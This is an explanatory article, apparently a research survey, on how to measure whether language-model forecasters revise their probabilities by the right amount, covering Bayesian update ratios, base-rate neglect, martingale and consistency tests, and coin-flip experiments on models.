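# Measuring whether language-model forecasters update enough on new evidence

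## What it means for a forecaster to update too little

A language-model forecaster is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that answers questions about future events with probabilities. Researchers usually judge these forecasters one forecast at a time, often against prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. But news keeps arriving while a question is open, so a forecaster can also err in how much it changes its initial probability. An *update* is the change in a stated probability between two moments, or between two prompts that contain different evidence. It is harder to determine whether a model's updates are large enough than whether its forecasts are accurate.

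### From question to outcome

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes the usual setup. Each question has a yes-or-no answer and a rule that names the source that will settle it. One question, dated July 1, 2026, asks whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6 percent, which was the first estimate for the previous quarter. The model receives the question, the date and search tools that return only pages from before that date. It reads what it finds and returns a probability *p* that the answer is yes. The outcome *y* is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The Office for National Statistics settled this question when it published its estimate on August 13.

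A forecaster may use only what was public on the forecast date. By July 1, the second quarter had ended and the growth had happened, but nobody had published the number. The model's training data must also stop before the forecast date, or the model may reproduce the answer from that data instead of forecasting it.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the events happen. In an example from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), if a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen.

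The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all questions. Lower is better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is *q*, the expected penalty for stating *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast, so a forecaster does best by stating *p* = *q*. A *proper scoring rule* is any score for which an honest forecast gives the best expected result.

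Calibration alone is a weak test of whether a forecaster uses news. If 30 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who answers 30 percent to all of them is perfectly calibrated. So is one who reads the news and answers 60 percent to 40 questions, of which 24 turn out yes, and 10 percent to the other 60, of which 6 do. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.15, and the whole difference comes from the second forecaster separating likelier events from less likely ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies Murphy's standard 1973 decomposition of the Brier score, which has three terms. *Reliability* measures calibration, *resolution* measures how well forecasts sort events into groups with different outcome rates, and *uncertainty* measures how evenly the outcomes split between yes and no.

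A good score does not show that a forecaster updated by the right amount. Wang and colleagues use a rescaled Brier score, on which a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50 points and perfect forecasts score 100. Search tools raised the scores of all eight models tested both with and without them, by an average of 3.4 points. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, was the most accurate model without search and gained only 2.4 points from it, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, gained 5.8. The gain from search depends on both how much evidence a model finds and how much weight it gives that evidence. Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question, while Kimi K3 was one of the two models that read the most, so the difference in their gains does not show that Opus 5.5 responds less to evidence.

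### The correct size of an update

Bayes' rule supplies the standard for that weight. It is simplest in *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event will happen as if it will not. Suppose a model gives a 10 percent probability that two companies will merge by the end of the year, and a newspaper then reports that they are in talks. If such a report is nine times as likely when the merger is coming as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the old odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, so the new probability should be 50 percent.

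A model that answers 25 percent has moved in the right direction but not far enough. Its odds are now 1 to 3, so it has multiplied them by 3 when the evidence warranted a factor of 9. Bayes' rule becomes addition in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, so the model has added log 3, half the warranted log 9. Its *update ratio*, the observed change in log-odds divided by the warranted change, is 0.5.

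Percentage points would give a less stable measure. The model moved 15 points when the evidence warranted 40. If it had started at 50 percent, the same report should have moved it to 90 percent. Adding half the warranted log-odds, as before, would have moved it to 75 percent, which is 25 points out of 40. The model makes half the warranted update in both cases when measured in log-odds, but the fraction measured in percentage points changes with the starting forecast.

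The outcome of a single question cannot show that a model updated too little. If the right forecast was 50 percent, the merger falls through half the time, and a model that said 25 percent then gets a better Brier score (0.06) than one that said 50 (0.25). When the merger happens, the model that said 25 percent scores 0.56 and the other again scores 0.25. The first model's average is therefore worse, 0.31 against 0.25, but the difference becomes clear only over many questions. In real forecasting, nobody knows that a newspaper report has a likelihood ratio of 9, so measuring updates requires a *reference update* to compare them with. This must come from a problem where Bayes' rule gives a computable answer, from a human crowd or from a market.

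### Conservatism, base-rate neglect and anchoring

Psychologists use *conservatism* to mean giving new evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people usually revised their probabilities by less than the rule prescribes.

The classic problem uses two bags of poker chips, one 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, the other 30 percent red and 70 percent blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip favours the mostly red bag by 7 to 3, and each blue chip cancels one red, so the four surplus reds give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability of the mostly red bag is therefore 97 percent. A person who answers 75 percent has moved about a third as far as they should in log-odds.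 This shortfall is typical by the rule of thumb in Edwards (2013), *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reissue of a 1968 text, that people need two to five observations to move as far as one observation should move them. Edwards attributed most of the shortfall to people failing to combine the evidence from several chips, even though they understood each chip well enough.

*Base-rate neglect* means giving the prior probability less weight than Bayes' rule does, and it can make a forecaster's answer move too far instead of too little. In one medical problem, 1 percent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and a mammogram comes back positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. The likelihood ratio is a little over 8, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8 percent chance of cancer. Most of the physicians Eddy asked,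 in work from 1982, answered 70 to 80 percent. Going from 1 percent to 75 percent is an update ratio of about 2.7, so a test that measured only the size of the movement would classify it as an overreaction to the mammogram. The physicians' real error may have been forgetting how rare the disease is.

The two faults can occur together. According to *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, people underweight the prior, the evidence, or both. A formula with two weights keeps them apart:

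$$\log(\text{new odds}) = a \log(\text{old odds}) + b \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. Base-rate neglect is *a* below 1, and conservatism is *b* below 1.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a number already seen, such as an earlier forecast or a market price. In the merger example, suppose a model that has read the newspaper report answers 50 percent, as it should, but answers 30 percent when the prompt also includes a figure of 15 percent from a random-number generator. The model handled the report correctly, so deleting the figure would fix the error. Deleting a figure wouldn't fix a conservative forecaster, because its error comes from giving the report too little weight.

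Real prompts are harder to judge because a market price is evidence, and a forecaster should often stay near it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) therefore shows models the same number under two descriptions, as the output of a random generator and as a figure from a reliable source. A model that shifts its estimate towards the random number is plainly making an error. Earlier findings on anchoring in language models are mixed. Takenami and colleagues (2025) saw less of it in reasoning models during price negotiations, while Lou and Sun (2026) found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when the models were told to ignore the number.

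The word "conservative" also has a looser use. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of models that received both news and market prices, applies it to probabilities less extreme than the market's. This use describes the forecast itself rather than the updates that led to it. Small updates could produce such a forecast, but so could a general tendency to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1.

### The martingale property

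Bayes' rule also requires a forecaster's expected future probability to equal its present one, which is called the *martingale property*. If a forecaster gives 10 percent now but expects to give 20 percent next week, on average, its current forecast should already be higher. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) explains that merely contemplating data that might arrive adds no information, so it should leave the probability unchanged.

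In the merger example, suppose the newspaper report has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the merger is coming and a 10 percent chance if it is not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 9. If the forecast starts at 10 percent, the overall chance of seeing the report is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. The forecast rises to 50 percent if the report appears and drops to about 1.2 percent if it does not, because the absence of a report is also evidence. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 0.18 × 50 + 0.82 × 1.2, which comes to 10 percent, the same as the starting forecast.

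The martingale property allows large changes in a forecast and rules out only predictable ones. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) says that the direction of an update should not be predictable in advance. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis at 30 percent from vital signs alone. Laboratory results may raise or lower that estimate sharply, but if the average estimate across the possible results would be 45 percent, the model is underestimating the risk now.

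### Tests that need no outcomes

When events resolve quickly, their outcomes can be used to train forecasters as well as score them. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B by rewarding its forecasts with a proper scoring rule after events had resolved. Its Brier score improved by 27 percent and its calibration error halved. But a question about 2040 provides no such feedback until 2040, and long-range questions often matter most for decisions. Wang and colleagues avoid the wait by asking about past dates, but this works only for kinds of events that have a usable history. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) mention pandemic questions before 2020 as a kind that had no such history.

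In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed getting around this by looking for forecasts that cannot all be right. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, and anyone can check that before the first match. Paleka and colleagues extended the idea to ten kinds of check and built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. One of the ten, the expected-evidence check, is closely related to the martingale property. It tests whether a forecast equals the average of the model's forecasts if some other event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability the model gives each case.

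The same logic applies to forecasts made at different times. If today's probability should equal the average of tomorrow's, a researcher can test a model's successive forecasts against one another without knowing the outcome. He et al. built a score on this principle, and Gögl et al. turned it into a training penalty.

A forecaster can pass the expected-evidence check by never changing its answer. If the model in the merger example says 10 percent whether or not the report appears, its later forecasts average 10 percent, which exactly matches its first forecast. Gögl and colleagues note that any such *constant forecaster* receives zero penalty, so they always combine the penalty with a second objective that ties predictions to real targets. Paleka and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the expected-evidence check and at least two others.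 When they adjusted one model's forecasts to agree with each other, agreement improved on the checks they had adjusted for, but accuracy did not reliably improve.

Rewarding a model for agreement between its forecasts over time is a bigger problem when the model underreacts to new evidence than when it overreacts. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared the revisions of small open models with those of a human crowd and found the models' revisions far too small. The reward gives such a model no reason to revise more, and a model that never changed its forecast would get full marks.

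## Theory: the right size of an update and what each test can detect

The update ratio does not identify the cause of a shortfall, and a forecaster with two faults can score a perfect 1. It also requires a likelihood ratio, which real news does not come with. Psychologists and economists have devised tests that separate the faults or do without the likelihood ratio, but each test misses some kind of bad forecaster.

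### Separating the two weights

The formula with a weight *a* on the prior and a weight *b* on the evidence comes from *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (Grether, 1980), which experimentally tested psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates. The claim held for participants who were inexperienced or financially unmotivated. To estimate the weights, a researcher gives a forecaster many problems with known priors and likelihood ratios, then fits *a* and *b* to the answers by regression.

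In the merger example, the prior log-odds of −log 9 and the report's log 9 cancel, which gives 50 percent. The model that answered 25 percent has *b* = 0.5. A forecaster with *a* = 0.5 halves the prior log-odds instead of the evidence and ends at +log 3, or 75 percent. If both weights are 0.5, the two halves still cancel and the answer is 50 percent, which is correct. Other problems expose the difference:

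| Weights | Prior 10%, ratio 9 | Prior 50%, ratio 9 | Prior 10%, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1 | 25% | 90% | 4% |

At a prior of 50 percent, the prior log-odds are zero, so the answer depends only on *b*. The forecaster with both faults gives 75 percent instead of the correct 90. Evidence with a ratio of 1 isolates *a* in the same way. An experimenter could use a *placebo article*, a text on the topic that carries no net evidence. A forecaster with *a* = 0.5 would move from 10 to 25 percent after reading it.

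The forecaster with *a* = 1.5 gives its prior too much weight, and in the original problem it answers 25 percent, just like the conservative one. As Shavit (2026) notes in *Two base rates, two weights*, too little movement does not by itself settle whether someone overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. The update ratio has the same ambiguity, because under Grether's formula it equals

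$$b + (a-1)\,\frac{\text{prior log-odds}}{\log(\text{likelihood ratio})}.$$

It isolates *b* only when *a* is 1 or the prior is 50 percent. The regression also needs varied problems to separate *b* from *a*. If every question started at 10 percent and every report had a likelihood ratio of 9, the regression could estimate only the difference between *b* and *a*.

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) point out in *Base-Rate Neglect* that neglecting base rates can leave people less confident after supporting evidence. Suppose a forecaster with *a* = 0.5 forecasts 90 percent, then reads a mildly favourable report with a likelihood ratio of 2. The forecast should rise to 95 percent, but it falls to 86 percent.

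### Doubts about the strength of the evidence

A single *b* may not describe a forecaster. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An extreme case would be a forecaster that treats every favourable report as if its likelihood ratio were 3. Its *b* is 0.5 for a report with a true ratio of 9, but 2.7 for one with a true ratio of 1.5. A regression would average these into one number that depends on the mix of reports. A test that uses only strong evidence could therefore find that a forecaster underreacts, even if it overreacts to weak evidence.

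The researcher's likelihood ratio may also be wrong from the forecaster's point of view. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes a forecaster that follows Bayes' rule but doubts its source. In the merger example, suppose the model thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the newspaper prints merger rumours regardless of the facts. If it does, the report had a 50 percent chance of appearing either way. Averaging this with the original chances of 90 and 10 percent gives 70 and 30 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 7/3, and the model should answer 21 percent. A researcher who took the ratio to be 9 would calculate an update ratio of 0.39 and diagnose conservatism.

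An experimenter might be able to use Noor and Yang's theory to tell distrust from conservatism, by making a report rarer without changing the ratio of its two chances and seeing whether the update shrinks. With full trust, only that ratio matters, so a report with chances of 9 and 1 percent should have the same effect as one with chances of 90 and 10 percent. Grether's formula has this property whatever its weights. But under the doubts just described, the rarer report would move the model only to 11 percent, because an unlikely report is more likely to have come from an unreliable source.

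Language models, like people, often have good reason to distrust a news story. Any finding that a model updated too little on a story therefore includes a judgement about how reliable the story was.

### The sluggish forecaster and its errors

Once outcomes are known, a researcher can look for underreaction without estimating likelihood ratios. A *sluggish forecaster* moves in the right direction but covers only part of the warranted distance. Let *q* be the correct probability given the evidence it has seen, and suppose it closes a fraction *k* of the gap between its old forecast and *q*:

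$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + k\,(q - p_{\text{old}}).$$

Here the distance is in percentage points instead of log-odds, because outcomes average out to probabilities. The forecaster's revision is *k*(*q* − *p*<sub>old</sub>), and the gap that remains is (1 − *k*)(*q* − *p*<sub>old</sub>). Dividing the remaining gap by the revision gives

$$q - p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1-k}{k}\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}).$$

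Researchers can't observe *q*, but outcomes equal it on average. They can therefore subtract the latest forecast from the outcome (1 or 0) and regress that error on the last revision. If the forecaster updates fully, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that outcomes tend to be further in the direction of the last revision than the latest forecast was, so the revisions were too small.

In the merger example, the forecast should go from 10 to 50 percent. With *k* = 0.5 it reaches 30. The revision and the remaining gap are both 20 points, so the slope is 1. With *k* = 0.25 it reaches only 20, leaving a gap of 30 points after a revision of 10, so the slope is 3. A forecaster that overshoots to 70 percent has *k* = 1.5 and a slope of −1/3. With *k* = 0 the forecast never changes, so there are no revisions to regress on and the formula divides by zero.

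Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) introduced this test in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They applied it to the inflation forecasts of American professional forecasters from 1969 to 2010 and found a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.45. When they entered the new and old forecasts separately, the coefficients were 1.24 and −1.27, nearly equal and opposite, as the theory requires. They also cite a calculation by Crowe that using this pattern to adjust average forecasts would have cut their mean squared error by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2009.

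They estimated their slope from the group's average forecast, so it does not show that any individual forecaster was irrational. The average lags in two of their models even though each forecaster is rational. In one, forecasters update perfectly when new information reaches them, but some have not yet received it. In the other, everyone sees a noisy signal and rightly discounts it. The same could happen if a researcher averaged several language models that had read different articles. The test is stricter for a single forecaster because it knows its own last revision. If it used its information correctly, that revision could not predict its error. A model that failed to find a relevant article would still pass if it correctly used the information it had.

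A deliberate preference for stable forecasts produces the same slope. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider a professional who minimises squared error plus α times the squared revision, perhaps to tell clients a consistent story. The forecast that minimises this sum leaves a remaining error of α times the revision, which makes *k* equal to 1/(1 + α). We therefore can't tell from the regression whether a forecaster prefers stability or misread the evidence. By the same algebra, penalising revisions in training would make a forecaster update too little.

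*k* also need not be fixed. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that professional forecasts showed little sluggishness shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, whose importance everyone recognised at once. A slope estimated mostly on routine news may therefore be a poor guide to how a forecaster responds to a shock.

Random variation in a model's answers pushes the slope down, because an answer that happens to be too high increases the revision and reduces the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose a constant forecaster's underlying probability never changes, but each answer includes independent noise with variance σ². The covariance between error and revision is −σ², and the variance of the revision is 2σ², so the slope is −0.5. A researcher who overlooked the noise would conclude that this forecaster overreacts to evidence, when in fact it ignores all evidence. Researchers can guard against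 this mistake by measuring the *noise floor*, which is how much the answers move when the same prompt is run again unchanged. Averaging several runs on each date reduces the distortion.

One version of the test needs no outcomes, because it checks whether each revision predicts the next. If the correct probability stays at 50 percent, a forecaster with *k* = 0.5 that starts at 10 percent moves to 30, then 40, then 45, so each revision is half the previous one. In general, the next revision should on average be (1 − *k*) times the last, whereas a Bayesian's next revision is unpredictable. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues also tests for predictable updates. A constant forecaster again provides no revisions to analyse.

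### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give an exact test of whether a forecaster that keeps changing its mind is learning something, and the test requires no likelihood ratios. They measure *movement* by the squared change in the forecast, and *uncertainty* by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

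The proof takes two lines. For a single step from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction is

$$(p_1-p_0)^2 - \big[p_0(1-p_0) - p_1(1-p_1)\big] = (p_1-p_0)(1-2p_0).$$

The right-hand side is the change in the forecast multiplied by (1 − 2 × the previous forecast). A Bayesian's expected change is zero by the martingale property, so the expected excess is also zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to any number of forecasts.

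The factor 1 − 2*p*<sub>0</sub> is positive when *p*<sub>0</sub> is below 50 percent and negative when it is above, so a rise from below 50 percent or a fall from above it counts as positive excess. Forecasts therefore tend to drift towards 50 percent when the average excess is positive, and towards 0 or 1 when it is negative.

In the merger example, underreaction makes the average forecast drift towards certainty. A forecaster with *b* = 0.5 goes from 10 percent to 25 if the report appears and to 3.6 if it does not. The report has an 18 percent chance of appearing, so the average new forecast is 7.4 percent, 2.6 points below the starting forecast. The average falls because halving the change in log-odds takes 25 points off the 40-point rise that Bayes' rule calls for, but little more than 2 off the 8.8-point fall. The expected excess is −0.026 × 0.8, or about −0.02. With *b* = 1.5, the possible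 forecasts are 75 and 0.4 percent, which average 13.8, and the expected excess is about +0.03.

The test also detects the error of the forecaster with *a* and *b* both at 0.5, which correctly forecast 50 percent after the report. If no report appears, it stays at 10 percent when it should drop to 1.2 percent. Its average forecast is 17.2 percent, and the excess is +0.06.

Underreaction in percentage points takes longer to detect. A forecaster with *k* = 0.5 goes to 30 percent with the report and 5.6 percent without it. These forecasts still average 10 percent, so its expected excess on this step is zero. The error appears at the next step, when the forecaster starts from probabilities that lag behind the evidence. If that step is the outcome itself, entered as a final forecast of 0 or 1, the expected excess is about −0.018. A researcher who looked at only one revision per question would miss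 the error.

Other bad forecasters pass the test regardless of the number of steps. At 50 percent the factor 1 − 2*p*<sub>0</sub> is zero, so a forecaster could jump from 50 to 75 percent every time, for no reason, without affecting the result. Grether's regression is clearest there, so the two tests complement each other. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a signal passes, because their forecasts match those of a Bayesian who never received it. A forecaster that never changes its forecast also passes, because it has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. If it starts at the right prior, it passes even after the researcher adds the outcomes.

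Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received a series of signals, each favoring one of two outcomes by a likelihood ratio of 3. With 20 signals before the outcome, the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was close to *b*: 0.73 for *b* = 0.75 and 1.27 for *b* = 1.25. Base-rate neglect affected the ratio much more, raising it to 2.44 for *a* = 0.75. Modest underreaction was harder to detect. In longer simulations with *b* = 0.85, the test comparing movement with uncertainty reduction rejected Bayesian updating 25 percent of the time with 30 series of forecasts and 63 percent with 100. A test of whether one revision predicted the next rejected it only 14 percent of the time with 100 series.

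Noise affects this test too, because it inflates movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected excess at each step. If a model's answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the noise adds 0.005 per step. Over 100 daily forecasts this totals 0.5, twice the largest possible reduction in uncertainty. A model that updates too little could easily appear to overreact if it is queried every day. Skipping dates does not bias the test, so a researcher can limit the effect of noise by using forecasts that are further apart.

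Human forecasters also fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Noise alone could explain this only if forecasts near 50 percent had random errors with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. A model that moved as much as the typical volunteer would therefore be moving too much. Errors can also cancel out in an average. In another of their datasets, total movement nearly matched the total fall in uncertainty, but forecasts overreacted early and underreacted late.

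### Consistency checks on a single date

The ten checks of Paleka and colleagues do not follow a forecast through time. They compare a model's answers to logically related questions, so a researcher can run them all on one day. A forecaster that says 50 percent to everything, including conditional questions, passes seven of the ten:

| Check | What must hold | Constant 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | passes |
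| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | passes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | passes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | passes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | passes |
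| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | fails: 0.5 against 1 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | fails: 0.25 against 0.5 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | fails: 0.125 against 0.5 |

Even on the conditional check, which it fails, the 50 percent forecaster's violation is about as large as those of real models. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The 50 percent forecaster's violation is 0.069 by their formula. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.062 on questions generated from news articles, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 0.07.

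A slightly more sophisticated forecaster can pass all ten while ignoring evidence. Suppose it gives the merger a 10 percent chance and the newspaper report an 18 percent chance, and treats them as unrelated. It then gives the merger 10 percent whether or not the report appears, and puts the chance of both at 0.1 × 0.18, or 1.8 percent. These forecasts satisfy every equation in the table. The right figure for both is 9 percent, but logic alone can't establish that, because it depends on how the report and the merger are actually related.

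A forecaster can also pass the checks with updates of the wrong size. In the merger example, the forecaster with *b* = 0.5 gives conditional forecasts of 25 and 3.6 percent, which average 7.4 instead of 10. Its violation on the statistical version of the expected-evidence check is 0.07, well below the cutoff of 0.129. The overreacting forecaster with *b* = 1.5 scores 0.09 and passes too. Paleka and colleagues need some tolerance because models give slightly different answers each time, but that tolerance also allows large errors in updating to pass.

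They did not include a separate check for Bayesian updates because they thought the three checks with conditional questions covered conditional probabilities. But those questions elicit the forecast a model would make if an event happened, and don't test whether it makes that forecast after reading that the event has happened.

Consistency was correlated with accuracy in some cases. Across the models tested, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on the news questions. For the expected-evidence check, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

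A program called ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's forecasts to make them consistent, but the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy. It asks the model several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent set that an imaginary trader would bet towards. If a model gives 70 percent to one wording of a question and 40 percent to another, the program returns 55.5 percent for both. Four rounds of enforcing the negation check on GPT-4o-mini cut its negation violations from 0.036 to 0.004, but its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and its average violation over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046.

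Some other versions did better. When the program enforced the expected-evidence check four times, those violations fell by half and the Brier score improved to 0.173. Enforcing the paraphrase check improved the score to 0.175. Part of the gain may come from averaging several noisy answers to the same question. But the score worsened to 0.202 when the program enforced the negation and paraphrase checks together.

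### Which tests catch which forecaster

The next table shows how each test would come out for four forecasters, assuming their answers contain no noise and there are enough questions to average out chance. The sluggish and overreacting forecasters start from a correct prior.

| Test | Constant | Sluggish | Bayesian | Overreacting | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update ratio | 0 | between 0 and 1 | 1 | above 1 | likelihood ratios |
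| Grether's regression | *b* = 0 | *b* between 0 and 1 | *a* = *b* = 1 | *b* above 1 | likelihood ratios and varied priors |
| Error against last revision | no estimate | positive | 0 | negative | outcomes |
| Next revision against last | no estimate | positive | 0 | negative | at least three forecasts per question |
| Movement minus uncertainty reduction | 0 | negative | 0 | positive | a series of forecasts, not all at 50% |
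| Expected-evidence check | passes | can pass | passes | can pass | conditional forecasts |

The update ratio and Grether's regression require an outside judgement of how strong the evidence was. The other tests do not, but they cannot show that a constant forecaster updates too little, because a Bayesian's forecasts would also stay constant if no relevant news arrived. To show that the forecaster should have updated, someone has to judge that relevant news did arrive.

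A reference update from a market or a human crowd can supply that judgement without a likelihood ratio. If a market and the model both start at 10 percent and the market correctly moves to 50, a model with *k* = 0.5 moves to 30 and a model that never updates stays at 10. Regressing the model's revisions on the market's gives *k* directly, without dividing by zero when *k* = 0. This works only if the market moved by the right amount. Outcomes can help check that, because if the market's revisions are the right size, outcomes should not differ on average from its revised probabilities, either in the direction of the revisions or against it.

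## Experiments in which the correct probability can be computed

Researchers who design the process that generates the evidence can calculate its likelihood ratio exactly, without having to judge how reliable a source such as a newspaper is. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, using bags of poker chips and invented case files. AI researchers now run them with coins, cards and fictional proteins.

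### The human experiments

In their experiments with bags of poker chips, Phillips and Edwards could separately vary the prior, the number of chips and the strength of the evidence from each chip. People were less conservative when the two bags had similar mixtures, which made each chip weak evidence.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that when evidence is weak enough, people move too far instead. If one bag is 55 percent red and the other 45 percent, drawing a single red chip should raise the probability that it came from the mostly red bag from 50 to 55 percent. Someone who answers 60 has moved twice as far as they should in log-odds. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people can tell which way evidence points but not exactly how strong it is, so they treat weak and strong evidence too much alike. The early experiments may have found so much conservatism partly because they used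 problems with strong evidence, such as the one with eight red chips and four blue.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested how much weight people give the prior. They told one group that a set of personality sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. The likelihood ratio of each sketch is unknown but the same for both groups, so their odds should differ by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. The average answers were about 50 and 55 percent, so the odds differed by a factor of only 1.2. In Grether's formula, that is a weight *a* of about 0.12 on the prior. Both groups answered 50 percent even for a sketch written to reveal nothing about the person's profession, although people who saw no sketch correctly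 answered 30 or 70 percent.

### Coin flips and model size

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, adapted the chip experiments to language models. In their simplest task, a model sees flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* flips is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

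If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, three heads in four flips give a 67 percent probability that the next flip lands heads, and 75 heads in 100 give 74.5 percent. Samanta and colleagues ran 100 flips of coins that land heads 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

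The models usually moved in the right direction. The smaller ones often stayed too close to 50 percent, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100. The error also depended on how the flips were grouped into messages, especially for small models. The average error of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 26 percentage points when each flip came in a separate message, 15 when ten flips came at a time, and 18 when all 100 came at once. The evidence was identical in each case, so a good part of the error came from the format.

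The overshooting is harder to interpret than the undershooting. Samanta and colleagues asked each model to predict the next flip with a single letter, and treated the probability it assigned to the letter for heads as its estimate of the coin's bias. But if a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the best single guess is always heads. A model could therefore put nearly all its probability on that letter even if it had estimated the bias exactly. Asking for a percentage would avoid this ambiguity.

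The same ambiguity affects their second task, in which a model is given a user's ratings of 50 films, infers which of four types of viewer the user is, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The largest Llama model had a smaller error than the smallest about the viewer's type (45 points against 61) but a larger error about the rating (53 against 28). Some error was unavoidable, because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. That does not explain why the largest model did worse on ratings, but a tendency to concentrate probability on the most likely rating might.

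A medical task gives better evidence that larger models exaggerate, although it has no computable answer. Models sorted patients into emergency, urgent, observation and routine cases. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models misclassified between 54 and 95 percent of the urgent cases, often as emergencies. Caution could explain the upgrades to emergency, but not the larger models' tendency to downgrade observation cases to routine.

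In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues also gave models biased coins, and attributed most of the models' errors to bad priors rather than bad updating. A model that starts out strongly favouring heads will be wrong after five flips even if it gives each flip the correct weight, so a researcher who looks only at the final answer can't tell whether the prior or the updating was at fault.

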